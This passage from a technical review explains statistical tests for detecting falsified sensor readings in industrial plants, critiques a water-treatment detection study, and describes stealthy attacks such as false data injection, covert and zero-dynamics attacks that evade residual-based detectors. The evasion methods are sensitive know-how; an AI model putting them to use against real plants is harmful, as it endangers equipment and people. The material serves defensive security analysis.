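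Engineers can handle correlated residuals in several ways, each with a drawback. They can test one reading a minute instead of one a second, but detection then takes longer. They can set the threshold by running the test on long stretches of clean, correlated data, but this requires many months of data if false alarms are to be rare. They can also predict each residual from the last one and test only the remainder, *r*ₖ − 0.5*r*ₖ₋₁. The remainders are independent, but the subtraction removes half of any constant bias, so a bias of one standard deviation in the residuals becomes 0.58 standard deviations in the remainders. The Kalman filter's correction step hid part of the bias in the same way.

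Correlated residuals also suggest that the model is inaccurate, because a Kalman filter with an accurate model produces independent ones. The engineer should then first try to improve the model. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) fed Kalman residuals into a CUSUM for a simulated chemical reactor, in the favourable case where the model is exact. Its method of setting the threshold predicted the test's performance accurately. A real reactor would be a harder trial because its behaviour changes as it ages.

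### An algorithm that does not assume normal noise

Das and colleagues tried to avoid some of these assumptions with an algorithm called AD-CPS. In their experiments, it compared the latest residual with the average of the last 20 and raised an alarm if the difference was too large. The algorithm needs no description of the attack. It also doesn't require normally distributed noise, as long as extreme values are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

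Das and colleagues also prove limits on false alarms and missed attacks. The proof for false alarms covers readings whose two predecessors were genuine, so it fits intermittent attacks better than continuous ones. The proof for missed attacks requires the combined effect of the false data to exceed the alarm threshold by a set margin. They leave smaller, stealthy attacks to future work.

The threshold that the guarantees require is too high to use in practice. With the constant from the proof and an error parameter of 1%, it is more than 600 standard deviations of the process noise, even for a single quantity. The researchers therefore scale it down until the algorithm gives an acceptable number of false alarms on clean data, as an engineer would with any other test.

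They compared AD-CPS with a CUSUM on a simulated pendulum balanced on a moving cart.

| Run | False alarms, AD-CPS | False alarms, CUSUM | Attacked moments flagged, AD-CPS | Attacked moments flagged, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 85% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 86% | 48% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 82% | 39% |

The table's measure favours AD-CPS, which scores much better than the CUSUM. The measure counts every moment of the attack, whereas the CUSUM is designed to raise the first alarm as early as possible. Das and colleagues describe the performance as comparable. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 1%, would mean 864 false alarms a day at one reading a second.

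The simulated attack also fluctuated randomly, with up to ten times the variance of the sensor noise. A constant bias would be harder to detect, because it shifts the 20-reading average as well as the latest residual. If the oven's residuals all rose by 2 °C, the difference between the latest residual and the average would be 1.9 °C in the first second and zero, on average, after 20 seconds. AD-CPS could therefore supplement a CUSUM but not replace it.

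### Many sensors at once

Testing each sensor separately ignores the relationships between sensors. Suppose a larger oven has two probes whose readings have a correlation of 0.9. If both read 0.75 °C high, the oven is probably a little warm. If one reads 0.75 °C high and the other 0.75 °C low, something is wrong, although each reading is only 1.5 standard deviations from normal.

*Hotelling's T²* takes the correlation into account. It is the chi-square score applied to the readings' deviations from their usual averages, and for two sensors with correlation *ρ* it is

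*T*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − *ρ*²)

*T*² is 2.4 when both probes are high, far below the threshold of 11.8, but 45 when they disagree. Engineers need a higher threshold if they have little clean data to estimate the correlations from.

With hundreds of sensors, many of them nearly duplicates, *T*² becomes unreliable because small errors in the estimated correlations have large effects. Engineers then use *principal component analysis*, which finds a few combinations of readings that account for most of the normal variation. They calculate *T*² for those combinations only. A second score, the *squared prediction error* (SPE), covers the rest. It adds up the squared differences between the readings and the closest set of values that fits the normal pattern:

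SPE = (*z*₁ − *ẑ*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *ẑ*₂)² + …

For the two probes, the normal pattern is that they move together. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 0.27% for each score.

| Standardised readings | *T*² (threshold 9) | SPE (threshold 0.9) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.4 | 0 | Ordinary variation |
| 5 and 5 | 26 | 0 | The whole oven is too hot |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | One probe is wrong |

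A high SPE means the readings no longer follow their usual relationship, so SPE is the more useful score against an attacker who controls only some of the sensors. An engineer can then see which sensor contributes most to the SPE, but that sensor may not be the false one, because one false reading also distorts the values predicted for its neighbours. In the last row, both probes contribute equally, so an engineer would need a third measurement to tell which is wrong.

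The detector in the cooling-fan experiment used a similar score, the mismatch between an autoencoder's input and output. Xiao and Weng describe all such scores as the squared distance between the readings and a surface that contains every physically possible combination of readings. Principal component analysis uses a flat surface, and an autoencoder can learn a curved one. False readings that stay on the surface, such as two probes raised by the same small amount, leave the distance unchanged.

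### Accidents and adversaries

Factories have used control charts for decades to catch problems such as worn tools and bad material. These problems are not aimed at particular parts, and they usually continue until someone fixes them. Elhabashy examined what happens when an attacker who knows the inspection routine deliberately breaks these assumptions. In the study, the attacker changes the product or the machine but leaves the measurements genuine.

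Some weaknesses come from misuse of the charts. Elhabashy cites a car-parts supplier whose charts had control limits only during the day shift. Other factories plot the customer's tolerances instead of limits calculated from the process. In one simulation, an attacker shifted the average of 100 samples by 1.5 standard deviations. None of the samples crossed the tolerance limits, but 62% crossed the correct control limits.

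In another simulation, a factory charted only the average of each sample of five parts. The attacker made two parts larger and two smaller, so the average hardly changed. A chart of the range within each sample caught every altered sample.

An attacker can also corrupt the clean data used to set the limits. Elhabashy simulated an intruder who made successive parts alternate between too large and too small while the factory was collecting that data. This widened the limits so much that a later shift in both the average and the scatter caused no alarm, although 38% of the 250 samples would have crossed the original limits. A simple check for correlation between successive parts would have exposed the alternation. The oven had the opposite problem, because positive correlation made its limits too narrow.

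Elhabashy, Wells and Camelio (2020), in *Cyber-physical attack vulnerabilities in manufacturing quality control tools*, later brought these weaknesses to a readership of quality engineers.

If a factory measures every tenth part, no control chart can detect an attacker who alters only the parts in between. Elhabashy proposed measuring one part chosen at random from each group of ten, which requires no more measurements. In simulations, the attacker altered one part in every group but never the tenth, and the chart used limits of three standard deviations.

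| Change to the altered parts | Parts measured before an alarm, every tenth part | Parts measured before an alarm, random part | Share of alarms due to the attack, random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 371 | 213 | 48% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 370 | 30 | 93% |
| 5 standard deviations | 370 | 10 | 98% |

The alarms in the second column are all false. For the largest change, random selection cut the number of altered parts before an alarm from 369 to 9. Detection also improved when inspectors unintentionally took a part up to two places early or late, and the chart then needed 17 measurements to detect the largest change.

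Random selection was much less effective against the smallest change, and a CUSUM would not fix this. Because only a tenth of the measured parts are altered, the average shift is 0.1 standard deviations, well below a CUSUM's usual allowance.

The results do not apply directly to falsified readings, because choosing parts at random does not help if the intruder rewrites the measurement afterwards. The principle still applies if the extra measurement comes from an instrument the intruder does not control. If a technician checks the oven with a portable thermometer at unpredictable times, an attacker who falsifies the probe's readings risks being caught at any hour.

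## Which tests look for signs of fabricated data?

Tests on residuals need a model of the process, and many plants lack a good one. An engineer can instead check whether a sensor's latest readings resemble its earlier ones. Genuine readings have patterns in their spread, digits, order and noise that a forger may fail to copy. These checks work best on invented readings. They are much weaker against a small offset added to genuine readings, because the offset leaves most of the patterns intact. The calculations below again assume independent oven readings, except where they mention correlation.

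### Comparing two windows of readings

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two sets of readings, such as those from the last few minutes and those from a period when the oven was working properly. For every temperature, it finds the share of readings in each set at or below that temperature. The score *D* is the largest difference between the two shares at any temperature. If 50% of the old readings are at or below 200.0 °C but only 38% of the new ones are, *D* is at least 0.12.

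For two windows of *n* readings each, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% is about 1.36√(2/*n*). With 512 readings in each window, or eight and a half minutes of data, it is 0.085. To see what this means in degrees, suppose both sets are normal with the same scatter, but their averages differ by *δ* standard deviations. The largest difference between the shares is then

*D* = 2Φ(*δ*/2) − 1

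where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. *D* reaches 0.085 when *δ* is about 0.2, which is 0.1 °C on the oven. The test would detect an offset of that size, added between the PLC and SCADA, more than half the time.

A CUSUM is usually better at finding a steady offset, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also responds to changes in the shape of the distribution. If someone adds 1 °C to a random half of the readings and subtracts 1 °C from the rest, the average stays at 200 °C but the test statistic *D* rises to about 0.28.

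The test ignores the order of the readings, so *D* would still be zero if a genuine window were sorted from coldest to hottest, even though no oven produces readings in that order. A replay of normal data passes for the same reason. Genuine readings can also trigger a false alarm, for example when a probe drifts by 0.1 °C. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation puts the false-alarm rate nearer a third than 5%.

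### Last digits and first digits

People who invent numbers often favour some digits, and programs may round differently from the real sensor. Suppose the oven probe reports tenths of a degree. Its noise covers so many tenths that each final digit should appear in about 10% of readings. A *chi-square test* compares the observed count *O* of each digit with the expected count *E*:

χ² = Σ(*O* − *E*)²/*E*

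In 500 readings, each digit should appear about 50 times. If 0 appears 80 times, 5 appears 76 times and the other eight digits appear 43 times each, χ² is 39.4, which is above the 5% threshold of 16.9. Chance alone would produce a χ² of at least 39.4 about once in 100,000 windows.

The digits in genuine readings are not always uniformly distributed. A converter with steps of 0.25 °C can report 200.25 or 200.50 but never 200.31, so the expected digit counts should come from the sensor's own history. Using that history makes the test stronger, because a single impossible value is enough to raise suspicion. A forger can defeat the test by rounding values as the sensor does, or by shifting real readings by a whole number of steps.

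*Benford's law* concerns first digits. In many collections of numbers, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. *On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* describes how investigators use a chi-square test to flag data that depart from these shares.

Benford's law does not fit readings from an oven probe near 200 °C. Half the readings are just below 200 and begin with 1, and the other half begin with 2. For 500 genuine readings, the chi-square score against Benford's law is about 625, well above the 5% threshold of 15.5, so the test would raise a false alarm in every window. In Fahrenheit, the same readings would be close to 392, and all would begin with 3.

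In *The Newcomb-Benford Law in Its Relation to Some Common Distributions*, Formann (2010) used simulations to show that data fit the law only if most values are small, with a long tail of larger ones. Symmetric distributions, such as a sensor's readings scattered around its set point, do not fit.

Data from many sources can follow Benford's law even when no single source does. *Assessing Conformance with Benford's Law* cites a proof that numbers drawn from many randomly chosen distributions tend towards the law. This may explain why tests based on it have had some success with whole systems. Milano and Gómez-Expósito (2021), in *Detection of Cyber-Attacks of Power Systems through Benford's Law*, report that power-system data follow the law and propose using it to detect attacks on the software that estimates the grid's state. Aleksandrova, Lavrova and Yarmak (2019), in *Benford's Law in the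 Detection of DoS Attacks on Industrial Systems*, applied it to sensor data from a simulated chemical plant. They were trying to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker disrupts a system instead of inventing readings.

Even where the law fits, it misses some simple falsifications. Multiplying every number by the same factor leaves the expected shares unchanged, so the test would not detect a false scale factor applied to all the data.

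### Repetition and order

A replay has realistic values and digits, but the same readings should also appear earlier in the historian, where an engineer can search for them. Two independent oven readings, rounded to a tenth of a degree, agree about 5.6% of the time, so the chance that ten in a row agree is about one in three trillion. At one reading per second, comparing every run of ten readings in a day with every run from the past year takes 2.7 trillion comparisons, so a match would occur by chance about once a day. With runs of 20 readings, chance matches practically never happen.

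An exact search misses a copy that has been slightly altered, but the engineer can look for high correlation instead. If someone adds fresh noise half as large as the sensor's own, the copy still has a correlation of about 0.89 with the original. Among a year's genuine windows of 512 readings, the highest correlation arising by chance would be only about 0.25.

Genuine readings can also repeat. Each batch of cold parts may produce almost the same dip in temperature, so the engineer has to subtract the usual dip before searching. A tank level that stays at the same rounded value for an hour will match many earlier hours. The search also fails if the data historian never stored the original recording, or if the forger generates new data with the right statistics instead of copying old data.

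*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and a delayed copy of itself. With a delay of one reading, it measures how strongly each reading is related to the one before it. In windows of 512 independent readings, it falls between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time. Suppose the real oven has an autocorrelation of 0.5. A forger who draws each value at random from the correct distribution will produce an autocorrelation near zero, which is easy to distinguish from 0.5. Sorted readings, or a smooth curve drawn through a few invented points, will produce one close to 1.

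The correlation that caused false alarms in a CUSUM is therefore useful for detecting fabrication. But a replay preserves it, and a forger who has modelled the sensor's behaviour over time can reproduce it. Changes to the controller may also alter it in a plant where no one has falsified data.

### Noise as a fingerprint

Forged readings may also contain too much or too little noise. In windows of 512 oven readings, the measured standard deviation falls between 0.47 and 0.53 °C about 95% of the time. A value near zero suggests a frozen or heavily smoothed signal, and a much higher one suggests added noise. Comparing the standard deviations of two windows raises an alarm at the 5% level when they differ by about 9%, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic *D* reaches its threshold only when the standard deviation rises by about 40%.

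Low noise does not prove falsification. Some data historians save disk space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last one, which creates long flat stretches. The test also misses a constant offset added to live readings, because the offset leaves the noise unchanged.

*NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) tried to identify individual sensors by their noise, which differs slightly even between sensors of the same model because of small manufacturing differences. The researchers recorded 44 sensors, most of them in two water test plants or on a laboratory bench. They described each stretch of data with eight numbers, including the standard deviation, the asymmetry of the distribution and the strength of fluctuations at different frequencies. A classifier then matched new data to a sensor.

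The method identified the correct sensor 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of sensor. For 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors and two-minute windows, accuracy was 96%, compared with 5% for guessing. The fingerprints of the plant's level sensors remained usable over six months. The method also detected a second ultrasonic device that sent false echoes to the real sensor, with at least 99% accuracy.

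Those results are encouraging, but a continuous alarm needs a lower error rate. The classifier recognised data from one of the 20 sensors only 86% of the time, so with 720 two-minute windows a day, that sensor would cause about 100 false alarms. The eight numbers also include the average reading. When several sensors measure the same still water, differences in their averages probably reflect calibration errors as well as noise, and those differences would be harder to use when the water level is changing.

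Ahmed and colleagues note that a constant false reading lacks the sensor's noise, so checking it against the sensor's fingerprint exposes it. This check would have helped at one water test plant, where cutting a sensor's wire raised no alarm by default. But replayed readings include the genuine noise, and an attacker who has learned the noise pattern can add it to invented readings. The researchers advise retraining the classifier after each maintenance cycle.

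A running process adds its own noise, such as sloshing in a tank. *NoisePrint* (Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the method, takes its fingerprint from Kalman filter residuals, which contain both sensor and process noise. The method therefore works while the plant is running, but it again requires a process model, and the study excludes replay attacks.

Other researchers want to measure the fingerprint closer to the hardware. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) combines patterns in a sensor's analogue voltage with timing checks in a laboratory model of a water tank. *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (2025) warns that noise signatures are likely to change with temperature, load and age. It recommends using them to supplement digital certificates, not replace them.

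### A combined test for small changes

*Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support* (Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues, 2026) combined many of these tests to find changes that stay within a sensor's usual range. The benchmark was Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers attacked while recording its data.

One layer of the method combines the results of CUSUM and EWMA charts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a chi-square test and Benford's law into a score *S* between 0 and 1. The other layer is adapted from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images and other digital media. It divides each reading by the sensor's step size and takes the remainder. With steps of 0.05, for example, a reading of 2.51 leaves a remainder of 0.01. The software then calculates a score *G* from how the remainders are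 distributed, how one follows another and whether they are symmetrical.

A formula fitted to labelled data combines the scores into an index between 0 and 1:

index = 1/(1 + e^(0.41 − 2.73*S* − 1.94*G*))

An index above 0.60 raises an alarm. A score of *S* = 0.30 or *G* = 0.42 is enough by itself to trigger one. An operator can therefore see which layer caused an alarm, which is harder with a neural network. The method also runs on an ordinary processor and needs about a ninth of the memory of the most accurate neural network in the comparison.

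The researchers counted 36 attacks with visible effects and classed 12 of them as stealthy. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

| Method | F1, all 36 attacks | F1, 12 stealthy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM and EWMA | 74.6% | 61.2% |
| Remainder layer alone | 75.2% | 70.4% |
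| Recurrent autoencoder | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| Convolutional network | 84.2% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 93.0% | 78.6% |
| Both layers | 90.1% | 84.3% |

On the stealthy attacks, the full method scored 23.1 points higher than control charts alone. Removing the remainder layer lowered the score to 61.2%, with the same margin of error as the control charts. So either the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and digit tests added nothing, or the two results come from the same trial under different names.

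The remainder layer works only when the standard deviation of a sensor's noise is less than half a step, because larger noise spreads the remainders almost evenly and hides any pattern. The oven probe, with noise of 0.5 °C, would need steps larger than 1 °C. The data must also be recorded at a finer resolution than the steps, since a value stored as a whole number of steps leaves no remainder. Sokolov and colleagues report that the layer worked on 33 of 51 channels, but on only 2 of 10 in the plant's last stage, where the F1 score for stealthy attacks fell to 79.5%.

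### Do the study's statistics hold up?

The researchers divided the attacks into five groups, or folds, and tested each method on every fold. They then compared methods with the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the five differences in score by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one method. If two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs are equally likely. The most extreme result, in which all five differences favour the same method, accounts for two of these patterns, one for each method. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the methods are equally good) is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625.

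Sokolov and colleagues nevertheless report *p*-values of 0.038, 0.021 and 0.044 against the three neural networks, and one below 0.001 for removing a layer. With five folds, the exact two-sided test could not have shown a significant difference at the 5% level, whatever the scores were. A one-sided test would not explain the reported values, because its minimum is 1/32, or 0.031. Some software uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable for five folds and still cannot give a two-sided value below about 0.043. An exact two-sided value below 0.001 would require at least 11 pairs of results.

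The definition of a stealthy attack has a similar problem, because it requires readings to stay within three standard deviations of a 30-day moving average, and none of the recordings is 30 days long. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the official page for the data, lists the recording with these attacks as 11 days long, with only seven days of normal operation. The next longest runs on that page lasted 136 and 105 hours.

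The list of stealthy attacks raises more doubts. Number 18 is absent from the 36 effective attacks in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Numbers 14, 28 and 35 on that list interfered with valves or pumps and did not falsify any sensor readings. Number 7 raised a reported tank level above its highest alarm limit, so a simple limit alarm should have caught it. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes what appears to be the same attack. It lasted seven minutes, although the study's definition of a stealthy attack requires at least ten.

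The counts of the plant's equipment also differ between papers. Goh and colleagues list two flow meters in the first two stages and one sensor in the last, while Sokolov and colleagues report 14 and seven. Sokolov and colleagues also count 41 sensors and 10 actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) in the whole plant, whereas Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, count 25 and 26. Apart from the missing number 18, none of the attacks on the stealthy list targets the last stage, so it is unclear how the study obtained a stealthy-attack score there.

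The study reports using the public data set, but its acknowledgments mention only public reports and the data set's description. These discrepancies make the 84.3% very weak evidence that the method outperforms a neural network or a control chart. Checking remainders is still a reasonable idea for a sensor with coarse steps and little noise, and an engineer could easily test it on a plant's own records.

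### Many tests on many sensors

Combining tests increases the number of false alarms, even when each test works as intended. Suppose a plant runs five tests on each of 50 sensors, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test. It will get an average of 12.5 false alarms in every 512-second window, or about 2,100 a day. If the tests are independent, fewer than one window in 100,000 will have no false alarms.

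The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a window to 5% means running each of the 250 tests at a rate of 0.05/250, or 0.02%. About eight windows a day would still have false alarms, so the engineer should count tests over time as well as across sensors. The table shows the effect on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

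| Goal | False-alarm rate per test | Threshold for *D* | Matching shift on the oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for one test | 5% | 0.085 | 0.11 °C |
| 5% per window for all 250 tests | 0.02% | 0.134 | 0.17 °C |
| One a month for all 250 tests | 0.00008% | 0.170 | 0.21 °C |

The strictest goal reduces false alarms from 2,100 a day to one a month but only doubles the shift that matches the threshold. Corrections therefore sacrifice little sensitivity when windows are long. As with the CUSUM, correlated readings and occasional spikes can make these thresholds unreliable, so the engineer should check them on clean data.

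The Bonferroni correction is still valid when tests overlap, as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a CUSUM on the same sensor do, but it is then stricter than necessary. It also applies to research results. Sokolov and colleagues made three comparisons against neural networks, so they would have needed *p*-values below 0.017, and none of the three they reported was that low.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms, and works as follows:

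1. Sort the *p*-values of the *m* tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th value with 0.05*i*/*m*.
3. Find the last value that is no larger than its limit, and raise an alarm for that test and every test before it.

Suppose ten tests give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.2. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005, so two tests raise alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits rise in steps of 0.005, from 0.005 for the smallest *p*-value to 0.050 for the largest, so four tests raise alarms.

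The procedure can raise false alarms in up to 5% of windows even when nobody has falsified anything. Real attacks are rare, so more than 5% of a plant's alarms may be false. The procedure is more useful after other evidence has confirmed an attack, when investigators have to decide which of several hundred sensors to examine and can accept a few wrong leads.

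## Which falsifications can these tests not detect?

The tests described so far raise an alarm when readings are inconsistent with a model, with each other or with their own history. An attacker who changes several readings together can sometimes keep them consistent with all three. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help in that case, because the falsified readings get the same test score as genuine data.

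### False readings that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for software that estimates the state of a power grid. The argument applies to any plant where software fits a linear model to redundant readings. The model is

**z** = **Hx** + **e**

where **z** lists the *m* readings, **x** lists the *n* unknown quantities, **H** describes how each reading depends on them, and **e** is noise. The software estimates the unknowns by weighted least squares, with weights **W** that favour the more accurate meters:

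**x̂** = (**H**ᵀ**WH**)⁻¹**H**ᵀ**Wz**

It then applies a chi-square test to the residual, **z** − **Hx̂**. Suppose an attacker chooses a list of errors **c** and adds **a** = **Hc** to the readings. The new estimate is

(**H**ᵀ**WH**)⁻¹**H**ᵀ**W**(**z** + **Hc**) = **x̂** + **c**

and the new residual is

(**z** + **Hc**) − **H**(**x̂** + **c**) = **z** − **Hx̂**

The estimate moves by exactly **c**, and the residual does not change at all.

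For example, two equally accurate meters measure the flow in one pipe, and the estimate is the average of their readings. Each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the test raises an alarm when the sum of the squared residuals exceeds 9.

| Case | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Estimated flow | Residuals | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 101 | 99 | 100 | +1, −1 | 2 |
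| Both raised by 5 | 106 | 104 | 105 | +1, −1 | 2 |
| Meter 2 protected, meter 1 raised by 5 | 106 | 99 | 102.5 | +3.5, −3.5 | 24.5 |
| Meter 2 protected, meter 1 raised by 1 | 102 | 99 | 100.5 | +1.5, −1.5 | 4.5 |

Protecting one meter halves the error in the estimate and exposes the large falsification immediately. The small falsification passes this test but leaves a lasting difference between the meters' readings. With one reading a second and a threshold set for one false alarm a month, a CUSUM on that difference would detect it in about a minute.

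An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct a falsification of this kind. For the pipe, that means both meters. In a large network, far fewer are usually enough, because each unknown affects only the meters near it. One of the simulated grids that Liu and colleagues tested had 300 connection points, called buses, and 1,122 meters. An attacker would have to control more than 800 meters for the general rule to apply, but ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen estimate.

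Liu and colleagues note several practical limits on this attack. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids.

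### Curved models

Power flows depend on voltages through products and trigonometric functions, so a more accurate model is **z** = **h**(**x**) + **e**, where **h** is nonlinear. The physically possible readings then form a curved surface. Xiao and Weng show that false readings on or close enough to this surface still pass any test based on distance from it.

An attacker does not need an exact model of the grid. Xiao and Weng simulated an attacker who had past readings and knew the general form of the equations, but not the properties of the power lines. They tested six standard grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand patterns from Pittsburgh and 2% meter noise. They set the false-alarm rate to 5% and varied the size of the falsification.

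| Size of the falsification | Alarms, chi-square test | Alarms, learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of standard | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Standard | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Three times standard | 7.6% | 5.4% |

At the standard size, the falsified readings raised no more alarms than genuine readings should. The autoencoder, a learned detector, missed even more falsified readings than the chi-square test.

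The largest falsification is easier to detect than the table suggests. In 1,000 sets of readings, it would cause about 76 alarms instead of 50. If the sets are independent, chance would seldom produce that many extra alarms, so an engineer who counted them would probably notice. The attack also became easier to detect when the attacker had fewer past readings or controlled too few meters. Both detectors judge each set of readings separately, so a test for sudden changes might have detected the start of the falsification, unless the attacker introduced it slowly.

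### Attacks that also change the commands

An attacker who controls both the heater commands and the probe readings can hide a large change in the oven. For example, the attacker could reduce the heater power until the oven cools from 200 to 190 °C, use a model of the oven to calculate how far each reading should fall, and add that amount back. The controller then receives the same readings it would have received without interference, including the ordinary noise.

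Heater power was the main evidence of a simple bias inside the control loop, but here the PLC's record shows normal power commands. A separate electricity meter would show the heater using 5.6% less power than expected for a room at 20 °C.

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) described this type of covert attack and simulated it on two connected irrigation canals. The attacker kept the water in the first canal 0.1 m below its reported level. When the operators raised the set point to 0.94 m, the reading rose to 0.94 m, but the water rose only to 0.84 m. The attacker needed a model of the canals but no knowledge of the controller.

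The only visible trace was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 m in the second canal's reading as the attack began. Smith considered it undetectable among noise and small disturbances, but this is debatable because the ordinary flow disturbance in the same simulation moved the first canal by only about 0.02 m. The proof of perfect concealment also assumes a linear plant and an exact model. Errors in a real attacker's model would leave a residual, although it might be too small to notice.

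*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) proposes a defence against covert attacks and demonstrates it on a numerical model of a flight control system.

A *zero-dynamics attack* changes only the commands. Every reading is genuine, but the attacker chooses commands whose effects cancel out at the sensors. Suppose an oven has a heater at each end and one probe in the middle. If the attacker turns one heater up and the other down, the middle can stay at 200 °C while the parts at one end burn and those at the other remain uncured.

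*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) analyses a more general case, in which the hidden change is multiplied at every step by a fixed factor that depends on the plant. If the factor is 0.95, the change shrinks to 0.6% of its original size in 100 steps and does little harm. If it is 1.05, the change grows about 130-fold over the same period. The attacker needs perfect knowledge of how the plant behaves, and the attack can leave a trace at the start because the hidden change has to grow from zero.

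| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of all readings | None | The readings, and some way to disturb the process |
| **a** = **Hc** | How readings depend on the unknowns | Enough of the readings |
| Covert | A good model | Commands and readings |
| Zero-dynamics | An exact model | Commands |

Teixeira and colleagues note that an attacker who can replay only some of the readings must keep the disturbance from affecting the others, and doing so may require knowledge of the plant.

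These attacks may become detectable with different measurements or a different model. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025), for example, constructs residuals that reveal zero-dynamics attacks even if the attacker can interfere with every communication channel.

### How fast can any test be?

Many false readings differ only slightly from genuine ones, and a test then needs time to collect enough evidence. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures the difference. If *q*₁ is the distribution of the false residuals and *q*₀ that of the genuine ones, it is

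*D* = ∫ *q*₁(*r*) ln[*q*₁(*r*)/*q*₀(*r*)] d*r*

*D* is the average amount of evidence each reading provides. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, according to *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure a plant's vulnerability.

A classic result in statistics connects *D* to detection delay. If the readings are independent and false alarms are *T* readings apart on average, the shortest delay that any test can guarantee on average is roughly

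delay ≈ ln *T* / *D*

The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer. For a constant bias of *δ* standard deviations in normal noise, *D* is *δ*²/2. A bias of 0.5 °C in the oven's temperature reading is one standard deviation, so *D* is 0.5. With one false alarm a month, ln *T* is 14.8 and the delay is about 30 seconds.

The CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate took 28 seconds, which is about as fast as a test can be, so a neural network given the same residuals could not do much better. Halving the bias cuts *D* to a quarter and raises the delay to about two minutes. Under an attack of the form **a** = **Hc**, *D* is zero for the residuals, so waiting longer provides no evidence.

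The limit applies to a particular set of data, so engineers can get around it by adding data. A second independent measurement that reveals the same bias equally well doubles *D* and halves the delay.

### Judging a detector by the harm it allows

Researchers usually test a detector on a fixed list of attacks and report how many it catches. That count is of little use for judging a detector against an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it, because recall is then zero by definition. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed judging each detector by the most harm that an undetected attacker could do per unit of time, which they plotted against the average time between false alarms.

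Suppose the attacker can overwrite the oven's readings, and the prediction of 200 °C does not depend on them. The table shows the largest errors that cause no alarm in three tests, each set to give one false alarm a month.

| Test | Largest lasting error | Largest error in a single reading |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on single readings | 2.54 °C | 2.54 °C |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 13.6 | 0.25 °C | 7.05 °C |
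| CUSUM, allowance 0.125, threshold 46.8 | 0.06 °C | 23.5 °C |

With the CUSUM, an attacker can hide only a much smaller lasting error, but a larger brief one. Running the first two tests together limits the lasting error to 0.25 °C and the brief one to 2.54 °C, and produces about two false alarms a month. An attacker can reach these limits only by removing the sensor's natural noise, which a check for missing noise would detect.

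Errors can accumulate if each prediction starts from the previous reading. Urbina and colleagues studied this on a tank at the Singapore water-treatment plant. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3 m difference to make it overflow. The attacker made the reported level rise slightly more slowly than the actual level.

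A limit on single readings prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues considered that rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. The rate is also uncertain, because eight hours of normal data would contain only about three such alarms.

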